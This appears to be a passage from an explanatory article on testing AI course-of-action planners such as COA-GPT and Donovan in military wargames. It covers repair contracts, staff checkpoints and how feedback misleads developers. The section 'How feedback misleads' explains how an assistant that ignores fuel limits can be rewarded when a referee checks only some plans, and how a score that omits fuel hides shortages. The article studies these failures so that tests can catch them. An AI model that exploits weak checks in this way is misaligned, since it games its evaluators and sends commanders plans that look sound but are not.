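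By July 2026 soldiers were trying COA-GPT at Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large Army experiment at Fort Irwin in California. The US Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) says that leaders can now draw on a shared map to show the software what they want, and that regular experiments with soldiers have shaped its development. It also says that the platform could cut planning from days or hours to seconds, and names further refinement from soldiers' feedback as a next step. The article appeared on 24 July, five days before the trials ended, and reports no results, so it is unknown whether two years of development have lowered the casualties in COA-GPT's plans. Running the current version on the 2024 map, and then on a new one, would be a simple way to start finding out.

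### Why nobody repaired Donovan

In May 2025, testers at the Army War College found faults in Donovan's calculation, geography and memory. But GIDE, the Pentagon programme that paid for Donovan, could fund licences but not further development. Wilcox and Pfaff write that, as a result, "Donovan’s performance did not improve".

They also report that companies at a Pentagon conference in September 2025 complained that they struggled to get valid feedback from operational users. The college had such feedback but no money for repairs. Scale AI, which makes Donovan, likewise complains that wargame experiments are too loosely connected to funded adoption.

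The contract may be only part of the explanation. A company can repair its product at its own expense, but Wilcox and Pfaff argue that commercial incentives favour features for the widest market over movement tables for an army. They give no before-and-after scores, so "did not improve" is their judgement as organisers. When they wrote in December 2025, the college was looking at other ways to pay, including joint research agreements with companies and a federal programme for small businesses.

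A headquarters can avoid the problem by writing terms for fixing faults into the contract before the first game. For the brigade's assistant, these could include a fixed number of repairs, a deadline for each, the brigade's right to keep the logs, and a retest that the brigade runs itself. Without such terms, a brigade that found the fuel fault could at best warn its staff about it.

A warning is still useful. Because the college couldn't change the software, it tried to change how players used it by discouraging them from using AI at the start. A warning needs retesting like any other fix, and this one failed its first retest in July, when a team still anchored on Donovan's plan.

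### Changing the staff

At the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, most students struggled to get useful answers from the AI tool, and their enthusiasm soon turned to frustration. Chapa and Cantu recommend proper training on the tool before an exercise, practice on realistic scenarios, and coaching from a few colleagues who know it well. They would also give planners prompt templates and require the team to bring in the AI's output at checkpoints during mission analysis, the comparison of courses of action and the risk assessment. They mainly argue that the planning team has to change, because the tool will go unused if the team stays the same.

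Wilcox and Metcalf, by contrast, want planners to think about a problem before consulting the machine, and to stop using it whenever they feel they are losing their understanding of the plan, since a person will have to brief the plan and answer for it. They also advise staffs to break models during training exercises so that officers see for themselves where the tools fail.

A checkpoint can satisfy both if the staff does its own work first. In the brigade, the supply officer would list the limits on fuel, ammunition, water and transport before anyone opened the assistant. A template would then prompt the assistant to list the same limits, cite the paragraph of the order that sets each one, and give the distance, rate of use and total for every route. The officer would compare the two lists before the commander saw the plan. The comparison would also cover ammunition and water, which the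 calculator missed. For training, the instructors could hide a shortage in a polished plan and see who finds it.

Neither article tests its advice. The Marine college did not compare teams with and without checkpoints, and a compulsory checkpoint could easily become a box to tick. The brigade can find out by testing the repaired tool and the new routine both separately and together. Suppose the old assistant exceeds the fuel limit in 70% of its plans and the repaired one in 10%, and the staff misses 60% of such errors under the old routine and 20% under the new one. The share of orders that go out with too little fuel would then be:

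| | Old routine | New routine |
|---|---|---|
| **Old assistant** | 42% | 14% |
| **Repaired assistant** | 6% | 2% |

The repair looks like the better choice, but it may change how carefully people check. If officers on the old routine came to trust the repaired assistant and missed 90% of its errors instead of 60%, fuel errors would still be rare, at 9%. But the assistant still exceeds the limits on ammunition or water in 60% of the orders where those limits matter, and the share of such orders reaching the battalions with one of these errors would rise from 36% to 54%. Repairing one part of a tool can therefore make a staff's plans worse elsewhere, and testers will see this only if they keep measuring the unrepaired faults.

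### How feedback misleads

**Tuning to the last scenario** is the most familiar danger. After three games at the same river, the developers may add an instruction to prefer the northern road, and the assistant will look much better at that river. The instructions in the COA-GPT test included coordinates for one bridge and would have had this effect if anyone had built them into the tool. Besides keeping some scenarios back, testers can check whether each repair mentions anything that exists only in the game.

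**Rewarding plans that please the referee** is harder to notice. Suppose the developers keep whichever version earns more points from the referee. A plan that ignores fuel takes a bolder route and gains 2 points for speed. If the referee checks the fuel, it loses 6. With a referee who checks one plan in four, ignoring fuel brings an average gain of

$$2 - \tfrac{1}{4} \times 6 = 0.5 \text{ points},$$

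so the developers will gradually select for the very fault they meant to remove. The gain disappears only if the referee checks at least a third of the plans. An automatic score can cause the same trouble. COA-GPT's score gave 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and took away 10 for each friendly unit lost. It didn't count fuel at all, and a plan that traded losses evenly paid nothing for them. The remedy is to have software check hard limits on every plan, to judge the final version with a referee whose scores the developers have never used, and to report losses and shortages separately from the total.

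Developers can't fix failures that nobody logged. If a supply officer quietly corrects the assistant's fuel figure, the plan succeeds and the developers conclude that the assistant's arithmetic is fine. Saving every draft with the officers' changes will catch many such cases, but paper records make this difficult. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says that classified wargames remain analogue and that closed data practices prevent analysis across games. Scale AI wants machine-readable after-action reports, which would let a headquarters search for every plan that exceeded a limit.

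Testers can even estimate how many failures they missed, with a method that biologists use to count fish. Two observers watch the same game and keep separate logs. One records 12 failures and the other 10, and 6 appear in both. The second observer caught 6 of the first one's 12, or half. If that observer catches half of all failures, the 10 in the second log imply a total of about

$$\frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20.$$

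The logs together contain 16 failures, so both observers missed about four. The true number is probably higher, because the calculation assumes that the observers notice failures independently, but both are likely to notice an obvious failure, such as 40 tanks stopped on a hillside.
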